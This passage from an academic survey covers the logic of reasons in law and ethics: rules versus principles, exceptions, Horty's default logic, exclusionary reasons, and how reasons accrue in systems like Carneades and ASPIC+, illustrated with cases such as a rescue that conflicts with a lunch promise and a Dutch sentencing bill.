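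Their own thesis is that rules and principles have the same logical form and differ only in how many competing norms they exclude. A typical rule excludes all its competitors, so its reason is unopposed and the weighing is so trivial that the conclusion seems to follow directly, as in the last step of the sale. A typical principle excludes none, and most norms, they think, are hybrids that exclude some competitors and have to be weighed against the rest. Two rules can conflict without contradiction because each gives only a reason, but the conflict is a sign that they are not typical rules. A norm with no competitors leads directly to its conclusion whether people call it a rule or a principle.

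The current tenancy article shows why a hybrid might be useful. According to *Voorkeursrecht tot koop lijkt uitgewerkt na eerste overdracht* (Scholten, 2007), it binds the new owner only to lease terms that directly concern the use of the property in return for payment. A tenant's right of first refusal, for example, seems to lapse after the first transfer. The contract principle has thus lost its force only for the core of the lease.

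The legal theorist Arend Soeteman, a critic of Dworkin, denied that rules and principles differ in logical structure. Verheij and colleagues agree, but they object that his account, which rests on classical logic, contains nothing that corresponds to the differences people notice. Two years earlier, in a first version of *An Integrated View on Rules and Principles*, Verheij had shown why classical logic has trouble with conflicting principles. To avoid a contradiction between the protection and contract principles, we would have to write the result of the weighing into the conditions, with one statement for cases where both principles apply and one for each case where only one does. Two principles would need three statements and three principles would need seven, and nobody could identify the original principles from such a list.

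Dworkin could accept most of this and still claim a logical distinction, because whether a norm excludes its competitors or is weighed against them affects what follows from it. That is a matter of logic even if the norms have the same form. The spectrum is also a rough measure. A norm that excludes nine trivial competitors but not the one serious one would count as close to a typical rule, though a court would have to weigh it in every hard case. And a norm can move along the spectrum without being amended. The sale rule looks like a typical rule until the couple with the disabled child buy the house, and Verheij and colleagues remark that it is not one in such a situation.

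Hage did not consistently hold the thesis either. As the joint paper notes, his book *Reasoning with Rules* (1997) gives rules and principles different logical structures. In *Exceptions in International Law*, Hage, Waltermann and Arosemena (2020) wrote that rules can have exceptions but that it makes no sense to speak of exceptions to principles. They define an exception as a case in which a rule is applicable but does not apply. "Applicable" has a wider meaning here than in 1998. A rule is applicable if it is valid, the case falls within its scope and its conditions hold, even if something then removes the reason to apply it. By this definition, the sale of a rented house looks very much like an exception to the contract principle, unless one says that such a sale lies outside the principle's scope.

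### Exceptions that block and exceptions that outweigh

An exception can arise in two ways, and the same facts may fit both. Hage and colleagues show this with an example from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. A rule forbids sleeping in a railway station, to keep tramps from spending the night there. An old lady waiting for a friend dozes off because the evening train is late. On one reading, her case has nothing to do with the rule's purpose, so the fact that the rule is applicable is no reason to apply it. On the other, it is still a reason, but the undesirability of sending her away outweighs it. Hage and colleagues hold that logic can describe both options but that choosing between them takes substantive argument.

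The choice would matter if, for example, other passengers had complained that the station manager enforces the rule only against people in shabby clothes. Fairness to those people is a further reason to apply the rule to the old lady. If her situation only outweighs the original reason for applying the rule, the two reasons together may outweigh her situation. If it blocks the original reason, fairness alone would have to outweigh her situation.

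Legal theorists have also used both blocking and outweighing to model the standard maxims for conflicting statutes. In *Reason-Based Logic and law*, the next chapter of Verheij's thesis, a later statute excludes an earlier one that conflicts with it. Hage and colleagues instead treat the fact that a statute is later, more specific or from a higher authority as a reason why it outweighs the other.

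### Where the comparisons come from

Reason-Based Logic shows which comparison is missing in the nephew's case but not how the judge should make it. The contested step has to be supplied as a premise, which is a serious limit for anyone who wants the logic to decide cases. Hage and colleagues accept this limit. They call weighing a metaphor for deciding which set of reasons wins, and they add that there can be reasons for this decision too. In their example, a court must decide whether to prohibit the publication of a photograph. Privacy is a reason to prohibit it, and press freedom is a reason not to. The photograph serves no public interest, which is a reason why privacy outweighs press freedom.

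Hage also discusses whether a caravan connected to the sewage system is movable property. Being a caravan is a reason to say that it is, and the sewer connection is a reason to say that it is not. An earlier court decision that such caravans are immovable would be a reason to give the connection more weight. Without such a reason, the decision-maker has to choose which side weighs more, and that comparison becomes an unfounded premise of the argument. In the nephew's case, the legislature's choice about sales supports the comparison, but no similar choice does so in the case of the buyers who need the house for their child.

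If the reasons are evenly balanced, Hage and colleagues let the burden of proof decide. In international law, a state that demands reparation must prove that another state breached an obligation, and a state that pleads self-defence must prove it. One could merge the two rules into one under which a breach is wrongful unless it was self-defence. The merged rule would give the same results when the facts are known, but if the absence of self-defence were an ordinary condition of the rule, the state demanding reparation would have to prove that absence. Likewise, if the court in the nephew's case cannot say which principle is weightier, the result depends on whether the tenant must show that the lease binds the nephew or the nephew must show that it does not.

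## Priorities among reasons: a lunch promise and a rescue

Most conflicts between reasons are ones that no legislature has settled in advance. Suppose Tom has promised to meet Emma for lunch. On the way he sees a child drowning in a canal, and if he stops to help he will miss the lunch. He clearly ought to rescue the child, but it is less clear whether his promise still gives him a reason to go to lunch.

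The moral philosopher W. D. Ross discussed a conflict like this in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that a promise creates a prima facie duty, which a person ought to fulfil unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Making up for past wrongs and helping others are also prima facie duties. Ross was unhappy with the term because it suggests a duty that only seems to exist. In his view, Tom's duty to meet Emma is real and remains even while he is pulling the child out of the water. Tom should therefore feel some compunction, though not shame, about missing the lunch, and he owes it to Emma to make up for it somehow. Ross offered no complete ranking of duties and thought people had to judge in each case which was weightier.

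### From two reasons to one verdict

Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, use almost the same example, with a drowning friend instead of a child. They want a theory of how the two reasons produce the verdict, much as ordinary logic explains how premises produce a conclusion. Horty's own answer is a default logic, whose basic definitions Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, set out. A default theory has three parts: a set W of background facts, a set D of defaults, and a priority order < on the defaults. A scenario S is any selection of defaults from D, and it represents the ones a reasoner has decided to go by. Relative to a scenario, a default is:

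- triggered if its premise follows from W together with the conclusions of the defaults in S;
- conflicted if W together with those conclusions entails that its own conclusion is false;
- defeated if some triggered default has higher priority, and the conclusion of that default together with W entails that its own conclusion is false;
- binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

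A scenario is proper if it contains all its binding defaults and nothing else. If there is only one proper scenario, the reasoner ought to do whatever follows from it and the facts.

In Tom's case, W contains three facts: he made the promise, a child is drowning, and he cannot both have lunch and carry out the rescue. The lunch default has the promise as its premise and having lunch with Emma as its conclusion. The rescue default has the drowning as its premise and the rescue as its conclusion, and it has priority over the lunch default. The facts trigger both defaults in every scenario, so the outcome depends only on the other tests.

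| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither default | None | Lunch | Rescue | No |
| Lunch only | Rescue | Lunch | None | No |
| Rescue only | Lunch | Lunch | Rescue | Yes |
| Both defaults | Both | Lunch | None | No |

Only the third scenario reproduces itself, so Tom ought to rescue the child. Without the priority, the second scenario would also be proper. Without the premise that he cannot do both, the only proper scenario would contain both defaults, so it would follow that he ought to do both.

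Horty calls the premise of a triggered default a reason. The lunch default is still triggered when it loses, so the promise is still a reason, which matches Ross's view. But nothing in the calculation gives Tom a duty to make it up to Emma. To get that duty, we have to add a default from "Tom promised and did not come" to "Tom apologises". The rescue implies that he does not come, which triggers the new default, so the proper scenario now contains both the rescue and the apology. This gives the right answer for Tom, but the premise is too broad. It would also hold if Emma had already released him from the promise and he did not come, yet he would then owe her nothing. The premise has to include the fact that the promise was still a reason, so that Tom apologises if the rescue outweighed the promise but not if Emma had released him from it.

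Baum and colleagues propose an artificial agent that uses this logic to rule out actions. Dargasz (2025) built a first version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* and tested it in a simulated world with a narrow bridge and people who may fall into the water.

### Where the scales mislead

Many philosophers describe Tom's choice as weighing reasons, where each reason adds weight to one side and the heavier side wins. Nair and Horty accept this description for simple cases but think it fails in more complicated ones.

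Weighing is needed only when options are incompatible, but people may need reasons to decide whether they are. Suppose Tom's only evidence that he cannot both keep his lunch promise and carry out the rescue is a bus timetable showing no later bus. If he weighs the two before considering the buses, he may conclude that he ought to do both, and then that there must be a later bus, because people can do what they ought to do. This would be wishful thinking, so Nair and Horty infer that Tom has to settle some questions before others.

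The definitions above do not enforce that order. If we replace the fact "Tom cannot do both" with a default that derives it from the timetable, the lunch and rescue defaults form a proper scenario together, because their conclusions jointly contradict the timetable default's conclusion and so exclude that default. The timetable default also forms a proper scenario with either of the other two alone. Giving the timetable default the highest priority does not help, because defeat requires two conclusions that conflict given the facts, and here the conclusions are inconsistent only when all three are combined. Baum and colleagues avoid the problem by first working out which actions exclude one another and adding the result to W.

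A second difficulty is that weights can always be compared, while reasons perhaps cannot. Nair and Horty cite Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt he ought both to join the Free French and to stay with his mother. They contrast him with someone who has accidentally promised each of two identical twins a private dinner on the same evening. The twins' claims are equally strong, whereas the student's reasons may have no common measure. In both cases neither default has priority, so there are two proper scenarios. Horty describes two ways to read this result. On the first, the person ought to do each of the two things, even though they cannot do both. On the second, the person ought to do one or the other. The logic treats the two cases alike, although a small extra reason, such as one twin having already bought the food, would settle the choice between the twins but probably not the student's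 choice.

We can also have reasons for ranking one reason above another, as in the court's choice between privacy and press freedom. Horty's fuller system allows defaults whose conclusions are priorities, so the reasoning that uses the ranking also produces it. Pollock, by contrast, treated the strength of a reason as fixed.

### When standing by is a third option

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder version of Tom's problem, from the philosopher Frances Kamm. The child is now in a burning building, and Tom would suffer severe burns in the rescue. If his only options were to attempt the rescue or stand by, he would be allowed to stand by. If he could rescue the child without being hurt, he would have to do that instead of going to lunch. But when he can attempt the rescue, go to lunch or stand by, he may not stand by, because he could at least keep his promise.

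This is puzzling if each option has a single weight, because standing by seems at least as weighty as the rescue, the rescue seems weightier than the lunch, and the lunch seems weightier than standing by. One solution is to let the weight of a reason depend on which options are being compared. Avoiding burns is a strong reason for Tom to stand by rather than attempt the rescue, but it is no reason to stand by rather than go to lunch, since he avoids them either way.

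In Horty's logic, the burns can simply be a reason against the rescue, which removes the circle, but the verdict is still wrong. Tom may choose either way, so the burns default and the rescue default are left unranked. One of the two proper scenarios then contains only the burns default. In that scenario, Tom stays out of the fire and has no obligation to go to lunch, because the rescue default still defeats the lunch default even though he is not attempting a rescue. A default only has to be triggered to defeat another, which is also why the poor thief's sentence had no maximum.

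### Two aunts and an inconvenient wedding

Nair and Horty's main argument for weights is a case with the same structure as Nadia's. Max would rather not go to a distant relative's wedding, which is at an awkward time of year. Then he learns that his aunts Olive and Petunia will be there. He would not make the trip for either aunt alone, but he would for both.

Max has three defaults: Olive's presence favours going, Petunia's presence favours going, and the inconvenience favours staying at home. The inconvenience default has priority over each aunt's default and so defeats both. The only proper scenario therefore contains the inconvenience default alone, and Max stays at home, which is the wrong result. Eight more aunts would make no difference, because the test for defeat compares defaults one at a time. Extra mitigating facts did not help the poor thief for the same reason.

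We could give Max a fourth default, which has the presence of both aunts as its premise and going as its conclusion, and rank it above the default based on inconvenience. The only proper scenario then contains this fourth default alone, and Max goes. The two original defaults remain defeated, since the inconvenience still triggers a default that outranks each of them. If Petunia cancels, the premise of the fourth default is no longer true and Max stays at home, as he should.

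This repair requires a separate default, with its own rank, for every group of aunts that might matter, and ten aunts form 1,013 groups of two or more. It also fails to connect the joint reason to the individual reasons that make it up. According to Nair and Horty, Pollock treated such joint reasons as independent, and the philosopher Mark Schroeder assigned weights to sets of reasons without relating them to the weights of the members. Nair and Horty find this implausible because the pleasure of seeing both aunts is obviously related to the pleasure of seeing each.

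The alternative is to derive the joint reason and its priority from the separate reasons, but simply adding their strengths cannot work. Nair and Horty imagine two symptoms, each suggesting a different disease that Drug A treats, so each is a reason to give the drug. Together, the symptoms suggest a third disease, for which the drug is wrong. A theory would have to explain why the reasons involving the aunts combine and those from the symptoms do not. In 2014 Nair and Horty knew of no successful attempt, and the wider debate about combining reasons starts from this difficulty.

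### Colin's promise

Some reasons seem to change how other reasons count. In Raz's example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The education would be excellent, but the tuition is high, and Colin worries that choosing the school would undermine his support for public education. He has promised his wife to consider only the boy's interests when making decisions about his schooling. The promise has no bearing on whether the school is good. Raz regards it as an exclusionary reason, which means that Colin must not act on the tuition or his views about public education, however strong those reasons are.

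Exclusion is easy to confuse with disabling, which stops a fact from being a reason at all, and with attenuation, which only reduces the reason's weight. Whiting (2017), in *Against Second-Order Reasons*, distinguishes them with examples about Kelly, who has promised to meet Dave at the pub. Whiting uses regret as a guide to whether a losing reason remains a reason.

| Effect | Example | Is the losing fact still a reason? | Does regret make sense? |
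| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outweighing | Kelly has a weightier reason to go to the cinema | Yes, with its full weight | Yes, about the broken promise |
| Attenuation | Dave needlessly insisted on a pub that is hard to reach | Yes, with less weight | Less |
| Disabling | Dave releases her from the promise | No | No |
| Exclusion | She promised Dave to ignore her career when choosing their daughter's school | Yes, with its full weight | Yes, about the harm to her career |

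Horty represents exclusion as undercutting. He names the defaults so that the conclusion of one can be that another is excluded. An excluded default is not triggered, whatever its priority. Suppose that for Colin the tuition default outranks the education default. Without the promise, the tuition default prevails and the boy goes to a public school. The promise adds a default whose conclusion is that the tuition default and the public education default are both excluded. Nothing then opposes the education default, so Colin ought to choose the private school, even if the tuition rises.

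The strength of the promise doesn't matter to Horty either. Pollock required an undercutter to be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts, so that an unreliable witness could not discredit a reliable one. Horty dropped this requirement. The two witnesses, like Herbert and Simon in the swan example, are talking about different things, so it is hard to see why their relative strength should matter.

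In Horty's logic an excluded default supplies no reason, so the tuition stops being a reason against the school. This makes the promise a disabler. Whiting points out that Raz meant something else, but allows that Horty may be right about what happens in Raz's cases. Colin still has something to regret in Horty's version, because the promise excludes a default but doesn't change the fact that the tuition is high. That fact can trigger other defaults, such as one for cutting back on holidays.

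In Raz's version, if the tuition keeps its full weight and outweighs the boy's education, Colin has most reason to choose the public school but ought to choose the private one. Raz therefore has to reject the common view that people ought to do what they have most reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he considered this a strength of his theory and that several critics consider it a flaw.

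### Can anyone act on an exclusionary reason?

Whiting argues that exclusionary reasons, the kind Raz describes, do not exist. He starts from the principle that a fact is a reason for someone to do something only if that person can do it for that reason. Ordinary reasons meet this condition. Kelly, for example, can go to the pub because she promised to. But an exclusionary reason, like any second-order reason, concerns acting for a reason. It could meet the condition only if someone could act-for-a-reason for a further reason, and Whiting holds that "you cannot do something for a reason for a reason". Kelly can turn her attention away from her career because of what she promised Dave, but that is an ordinary reason for a mental act.

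Whiting supports this with an argument about credit. Suppose Kelly goes to the pub because she promised to, and she acts for that reason because someone will reward her for acting creditably. Whiting says that people who act for a good, undefeated reason deserve credit, and that Kelly plainly deserves none. He concludes that she was not really acting on her promise.

Keeling (2023), in *Controlling our Reasons*, argues that people have some control over the reasons for which they act. She grants that nobody can choose a reason at will. If someone offers her twenty euros to bake bread for the reason that it would make them happy, she can bake the bread but cannot make that her reason. Yet people criticise each other for doing the right thing for the wrong reason, and such criticism is fair only if they have some control over their reasons. Keeling argues that they exercise this control through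 their beliefs about which reasons are good. In her example, Julia volunteers for a charity to improve her CV. After reading some ethics, she decides that personal gain is the wrong kind of reason for volunteering, and she continues in order to help people.

Keeling calls her treatment of exclusion tentative, but it distinguishes two cases that Whiting treats alike. A reward is no evidence that a promise is a good reason, so it cannot give Kelly the belief she would need. Colin's promise to his wife might well convince him that money is the wrong kind of reason for this decision. He could then choose the school for the sake of his son's education, and do so because of his promise.

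In a separate reply to the credit argument, Sekine (2026), in *In Defence of Second-Order Reasons*, denies that acting for an undefeated reason is enough for credit. Someone who takes a full glass of apple juice over a tiny one acts for an undefeated reason but deserves no praise. If credit requires something more, Kelly's lack of credit does not show that she failed to act on her promise.

Sekine also discusses an experiment that bears on whether people can exclude reasons in practice. Researchers gave judges a sexual assault case and asked whether they would convict. Some judges also saw evidence about the alleged victim's sexual history and had to rule on whether it was admissible. Of the judges who never saw the evidence, 49.1% would convict, compared with 7.7% of those who saw it and ruled it admissible and 20% of those who saw it and ruled it inadmissible. If the last group had fully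 ignored the evidence, their rate should have been close to 49.1%. Sekine concludes that excluding a reason is hard but that some judges managed it. The figures fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because the judges chose their own rulings, and those who ruled the evidence inadmissible may already have differed from the rest.

Adams (2021), in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, accepts Whiting's point against Raz and redefines exclusion without referring to motives. On his account, an exclusionary reason disqualifies another reason from justifying a certain kind of choice. American courts disqualify a reason in this way when they bar an illegally obtained confession, which does not count towards the verdict even if it is reliable.

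Adams has to show that this is different from undercutting. In his example, someone adds something rotten to a tasty hamburger, so it is no longer tasty and nobody has that reason to eat it. If the diner is instead a vegetarian, the burger is still tasty and a companion may eat it for that reason, but taste does not count in the diner's own choice. The rotten ingredient changes the circumstances, while being a vegetarian changes the kind of choice the diner is making. Colin's promise is like the vegetarian case because it leaves the school and its fees unchanged but makes his question one about schooling under the terms of the promise.

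The legal philosopher Michael Moore objected that people cannot make moral reasons irrelevant. If an animal is suffering by the roadside, a law against stopping may outweigh its suffering but cannot make it irrelevant. Adams replies that morality leaves many choices open, and that social roles and institutions could not work unless they limited which reasons count. For example, a teacher's fondness for a student, however strong, does not justify even a slightly higher mark.

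The reply works well for marking but is less secure for Colin, because Adams accepts that exclusion has limits. Tuition so high that the family would lose its home would presumably release Colin from his promise, and he has to look at the size of the bill to know whether it is that high. Below that limit, though, exclusion can still lead to a different verdict from outweighing. If the boy's education only outweighed the tuition and Colin's concern for public education separately, the two together might still defeat it, whereas if the promise excludes both, they don't count against it even in combination.

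## Several reasons on one side: heat and rain, and a bill on minimum sentences

Some reasons are stronger together. Max would not travel to the wedding for one aunt, but he would for two. Other reasons are weaker together, such as the two symptoms that are each a reason to take Drug A. Anyone who weighs reasons therefore has to decide how strong a group of them is, and the obvious way is to add up the strengths of the individual reasons.

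Nair, in *How Do Reasons Accrue?* (2016), begins with a case where the strengths of reasons can be added. A cinema and a restaurant are on the far side of a bridge with a $25 toll. Suppose the toll is a reason of strength 25 not to cross, and the film and the restaurant are reasons to cross, of strength 20 and 15. Neither is worth the toll alone, but together they have a strength of 35, so it makes sense to cross for both.

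Prakken and Sartor give the standard counterexample to adding up the strengths of reasons. Heat is a reason not to go running and so is rain, but rain makes heat easier to bear, so a runner may mind the two together less than either alone. Suppose Rosa has not run for two days, which gives her a reason of strength 4 to run today. Against running, heat alone has a strength of 6, rain alone 5, and the two together 3. She stays in when it is hot and dry or cool and wet, and runs when it is hot and wet. If she added the strengths of heat and rain, she would get 11 and stay home when it is hot and wet. Another runner might enjoy warm rain so much that the combination becomes a reason to run.

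Addition also fails when reasons overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons not to shoot someone called Vic, that it would cause pain and that it would cause severe pain. Adding them counts the same pain twice.

### Witnesses and party guests

Reasons for belief can also weaken each other, and in their case we can calculate by how much. In another of Nair's examples, John and Bill dislike each other and rarely attend the same party. Suppose that, of the last 100 parties, John came without Bill to 20, Bill came without John to 20, both came to 1 and neither came to 59. Before we know anything about the next party, the probability that exactly one of them will come is 40%. If we learn that John is coming, it rises to 20 in 21, or about 95%. Learning that Bill is coming has the same effect, but if we learn that both are coming, the probability falls to zero.

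Pollock doubted that reasons combine by any general principle. One of his examples, which Prakken repeats, is a pair of witnesses who are more likely to confirm each other's statements when the statements are false than when they are true. Suppose each witness makes a statement in 60% of the cases where it is true and 40% of the cases where it is false. One testimony is 1.5 times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false. If the witnesses are independent, both testify in 36% of the true cases and 16% of the false ones, and the ratio rises to 2.25. But suppose they coordinate their lies, so that both testify in 40% of the false cases and only 20% of the true ones. The two testimonies together then count against the statement, even though each alone supports it.

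Addition is right for the independent witnesses. Nair (2021), in *“Adding Up” Reasons*, measures how strongly evidence E supports a hypothesis H by the logarithm of P(E given H) divided by P(E given not-H). For the independent witnesses, the ratios multiply, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so their logarithms add up. Witnesses are independent here if, once we know whether the statement is true, hearing one tells us nothing more about what the other will say. The coordinating witnesses are not independent in this sense. Reasons for action are harder to treat this way because they differ in structure from probabilities, so Nair uses a model from decision theory for them.

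### Choosing what to add

Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, defends addition by restricting what goes on the scale. Physical weights add up only if the objects do not overlap. A phone's weight already includes its processor's, so nobody adds the two. Likewise, Tucker does not add the weight of pain to that of severe pain, because they overlap. Heat and rain count against running only because they make it unpleasant, so only the unpleasantness, which is the basic reason, goes on the scale. On a hot, wet day it has a strength of 3. Barry Maguire and Justin Snedegar similarly distinguish derivative reasons from "load-bearing" ones, and hold that only load-bearing reasons contribute separate weight.

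The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the resulting principle Restricted Addition and cites Tucker's 2025 book, *The Weight of Reasons*. Under this principle, non-overlapping fundamental reasons for maximal options always add up as long as all disablers, attenuators and similar factors stay fixed. A maximal option is a fully described course of action, such as crossing the bridge, seeing the film and then eating.

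Suppose the film's only showing clashes with the restaurant's only sitting. Both are still reasons to cross the bridge, but we shouldn't add 20 and 15, because no one can do both. This is why the options have to be maximal, that is, full courses of action. Crossing for the film scores 20 − 25 = −5, crossing for dinner scores 15 − 25 = −10, and staying home scores 0. Without the clash, crossing for both scores 20 + 15 − 25 = 10.

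Nair had met the same difficulty in 2016. He proposed that only non-derivative reasons add up, which handles the cases of heat and rain and of the party guests. But his principle did not cover the case he started with, because the film and the restaurant are derivative reasons to cross. They are reasons to cross only because they are reasons to watch the film and to eat at the restaurant. He suggested letting reasons for different acts add up if the person can do both, and perhaps giving them less weight if one act makes the other harder.

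Tucker also considers diminishing returns. Helping Bert alone is a reason of strength 10, and so is helping Ernie alone, but helping both has a strength of 18. Since the two benefits are basic and do not overlap, addition seems to require 20. Tucker replies that each benefit attenuates the other, so each has a strength of 9 and the total is 18. This saves the principle but makes it less useful, because we get the 9s only by working back from the total, and 10 and 8 would fit it equally well. Tucker defends working backwards from verdicts to weights as ordinary scientific method. That is fair if the weights found in one case also predict the verdicts in others.

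### Combinations that block their parts

Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* (2005), does not look for a formula. He takes it as given that more reasons can make a case stronger, and proposes three principles for any account of accrual:

- A combination of reasons is sometimes weaker than its parts.
- A combination that applies makes its parts inapplicable on their own.
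- Flawed reasons do not join a combination.

According to the principle about inapplicable parts, a combination blocks the reasons that make it up. Suppose Rosa is deciding whether to run on a hot, wet day. Her reason to run has a strength of 4 and outweighs heat and rain together, which have a strength of 3. Heat alone has a strength of 6, so if it still counted on its own, she would stay in because of it, even though the rain has made it bearable. The combination therefore has to block heat even when the combination is outweighed. Prakken's justification, which resembles the requirement of total evidence, is that the comparison should use everything Rosa knows, and heat alone leaves out the rain.

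Heat can count separately again if the combination of heat and rain fails because one of the two reasons is flawed. Suppose Rosa inferred from a wet window that it was raining, but the water came from steam in the kitchen. Rain is then no longer a reason, so heat applies alone with a strength of 6, and she stays in. Similarly, the sale rule still excluded the contract principle when the rule was outweighed, but not when a court refused to apply the rule. Prakken objects that Verheij's system Cumula cannot represent this difference, because whenever it rejects a combination it also rejects all the smaller combinations within it, even if the larger one fails only because one of its members is flawed.

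The toll outweighs the film and the restaurant separately but not together. Nair found no case, however, in which something undercuts two reasons separately but not together. Prakken's principles also explain this difference, because they exclude flawed reasons, so an undercut reason never joins the combination.

Prakken's principle may have exceptions. Suppose the police question two habitual liars separately, and both describe a green van with a dented left door. Neither is credible alone, but it would be a strange coincidence for both to invent the same van. A defender of the principle can reply that the agreement is a new reason, separate from the two testimonies. This is plausible, though it means that two flawed reasons can still contribute through a third.

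### One rule for every group

There are two ways to put combinations of reasons into a formal system. One is to write a rule for each combination, as with the extra default that sent Max to the wedding. For n reasons there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups of one or more, so each additional reason roughly doubles the number of rules. A rule for the largest group is not enough, because any reason in it may turn out to be flawed, and then the rule for a smaller group has to apply.

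A computer can generate these rules, so Prakken thinks the more serious problem is how they handle flawed reasons. Suppose Andy and Bob give the same testimony. One rule covers a single witness, and another covers a pair and blocks the first. If we then learn that Bob is unreliable, an exception for unreliable witnesses in the single-witness rule has no effect, because that rule is already blocked and the pair rule still uses Bob's testimony. We would have to repeat the exception in the rule for every group that includes him. In real disputes, people first settle whether a witness is reliable and then weigh the remaining testimony.

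The alternative is to combine arguments inside the logic. Prakken's 2005 system builds an argument from each reason, and a general rule combines any set of arguments for the same conclusion. Another rule blocks the smaller sets when a larger one applies. Nobody has to write out the combinations or state Bob's unreliability more than once. But the logic still constructs an argument for each set, so the doubling remains.

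### Balancing arguments in Carneades

In *Formalizing Balancing Arguments*, Gordon and Walton (2016) avoid the doubling by putting all the reasons for a conclusion into a single argument. They think Dung's theory suits disputes in which the last unanswered objection wins, but not decisions in which people balance pros and cons. Their computer system, Carneades, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1, using a function that can depend on which premises people have accepted.

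Their main example is the choice between a Porsche and a Volvo. The argument for each car has premises about the car's type, price, safety and speed, and the argument's weight is a weighted sum of the properties that the buyer has established. An argument can even gain weight when a premise is false, as when the premise is that the car has medium safety and its safety turns out to be high. An undercut argument has a weight of 0. A proof standard is then used to compare the options. Under "preponderance of the evidence", an option wins if one of its arguments weighs more than every argument for the other options.

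A weighted sum suits evidence that accumulates. In *Cumulative Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Informal Logic*, Walton and Gordon give the example of Sherlock Holmes inferring that Dr Watson has come from Afghanistan. Watson's tan suggests the tropics, though he could have been somewhere other than Afghanistan, and his injured arm suggests a recent military campaign. Each observation adds support for the conclusion.

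For Rosa, we could use a single argument against running, with a function that returns 0.6 for heat, 0.5 for rain and 0.3 for both. This reduces three arguments to one, but the function still contains a separate value for each group of reasons. Carneades avoids listing those values only if a formula produces the right ones, and a weighted sum does not do so for heat and rain.

In Carneades, the weight of an argument can depend on which statements people accept, and which statements they accept depends on the weights of other arguments. The system therefore starts with every statement undecided and labels statements "in" or "out" step by step until nothing changes. This procedure is guaranteed to give a single cautious result, as Dung's test does, only if its steps are monotonic, meaning that anything settled from a given starting point is settled the same way when more is settled at the start.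 Gordon and Walton conjectured that the steps are monotonic, and Gordon later claimed this as a result. Prakken's *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (2019) gave a counterexample.

Suppose two arguments have no premises, and the one for p is heavier than the one for not-p. The proof standard first eliminates any option whose rival is currently accepted, then accepts the remaining option with the heaviest argument. If nothing is accepted at the start, neither option is eliminated and p wins. If not-p is accepted at the start, p is eliminated and not-p wins, so accepting more at the start reverses the outcome. Both outcomes are stable and neither contains the other, so there is no single cautious result.

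The example depends on an odd proof standard, under which a rival option with more weight can't defeat one that people already accept. Gordon could rule out such standards, but his system allows any standard.

### Comparing sets of arguments

Prakken's 2019 model keeps Gordon's aim of avoiding a separate argument for each group, but works within ASPIC+. Each reason gives one argument, and the preference order ranks sets of arguments. All arguments start undecided. Each round uses the labels from the round before:

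1. Collect the arguments for each conclusion into sets. A set must contain every argument for the conclusion whose premises are all in and whose undercutters are all out. It may not contain an argument with a premise that is out or an undercutter that is in. Arguments whose position is still unclear may be included or left out, so there can be several permitted sets.
2. Work out which arguments defeat which. An argument defeats one for the opposite conclusion if some permitted set on its own side is not weaker than some permitted set on the other. An undercutter always defeats its target.
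3. Relabel the arguments. An argument is in if its premises are in and everything that defeats it is out. It is out if one of its premises is out or if something that is in defeats it.

The rounds continue until the labels stop changing. Prakken proves that this procedure is monotonic, so it always has a single cautious result.

The procedure allows several sets because people may not know which reasons apply. Suppose Rosa knows it is hot but is unsure whether it is raining. The wet window suggests rain, but an equally good forecast was for dry weather. The permitted sets against running are heat alone and heat with rain. Her reason to run loses to the first and beats the second, so the two sides defeat each other and she reaches no conclusion. If the model compared only the largest sets, she would go running. Yet she could reasonably trust the forecast, and in dry heat she should stay in.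 Prakken gives an abstract example with this structure.

### The bill on minimum sentences

Prakken applies the model to a debate about a Dutch government proposal to introduce mandatory minimum sentences for people who commit serious crimes again. There are three arguments that the bill is good:

- Crime: the bill will reduce crime, which is good.
- Public: the bill answers the public's call for more severe sentences, which is good.
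- Norms: the bill has the symbolic effect of underlining norms, which is good.

There are two arguments that it is not good:

- Relations: the bill will harden the relationship between judges and the legislature, which is bad.
- Minor cases: the bill will force judges to impose severe sentences in less serious cases, which is bad.

Opponents also object that the bill will not reduce crime and that answering the public's call is not good. To keep the example simple, Prakken ranks the sets for and against the bill by how many arguments they contain. Suppose first that each objection is stronger than the premise it attacks.

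| Round | Permitted sets for the bill | Permitted sets against it | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Any of 7 groups | Any of 3 groups | Both objections and all unattacked premises are in |
| 2 | Norms, with or without Crime and Public | Relations and Minor cases | The two attacked premises are out |
| 3 | Norms | Relations and Minor cases | Crime and Public are out; Relations and Minor cases are in |
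| 4 | Norms | Relations and Minor cases | Norms is out |
| 5 | Norms | Relations and Minor cases | Nothing |

In round 2, up to three arguments might still support the bill, so the arguments against it cannot yet be in. By round 3, Crime and Public have each lost a premise and can no longer join a set. Only Norms is left to support the bill, against both Relations and Minor cases, so nothing defeats either of those two. In round 4 they defeat Norms, so the conclusion is that the bill is not good. Prakken combines some of these steps but reaches the same conclusion.

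Suppose that the objection about the public's call is only as strong as the premise it attacks. Then the two defeat each other and remain undecided. The objection about crime still succeeds, so Crime is out by round 3. The permitted sets for the bill are then Norms alone and Norms with Public. The second set has two members, as many as the set against the bill, so the two sides defeat each other and the labels stop changing without a verdict.

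This stalemate would remain even if the objection about the public's call failed completely, because each side would then have two arguments. Supporters of the bill have to defeat both objections to win.

| Objection about crime | Objection about the public's call | Arguments for and against | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 1 against 2 | The bill is not good |
| Succeeds | Ties | 1 or 2 against 2 | None |
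| Succeeds | Fails | 2 against 2 | None |
| Fails | Fails | 3 against 2 | The bill is good |

A system that compares reasons one at a time, as Horty's does, would give no verdict in any row if all five arguments were equally strong.

### What the ranking has to supply

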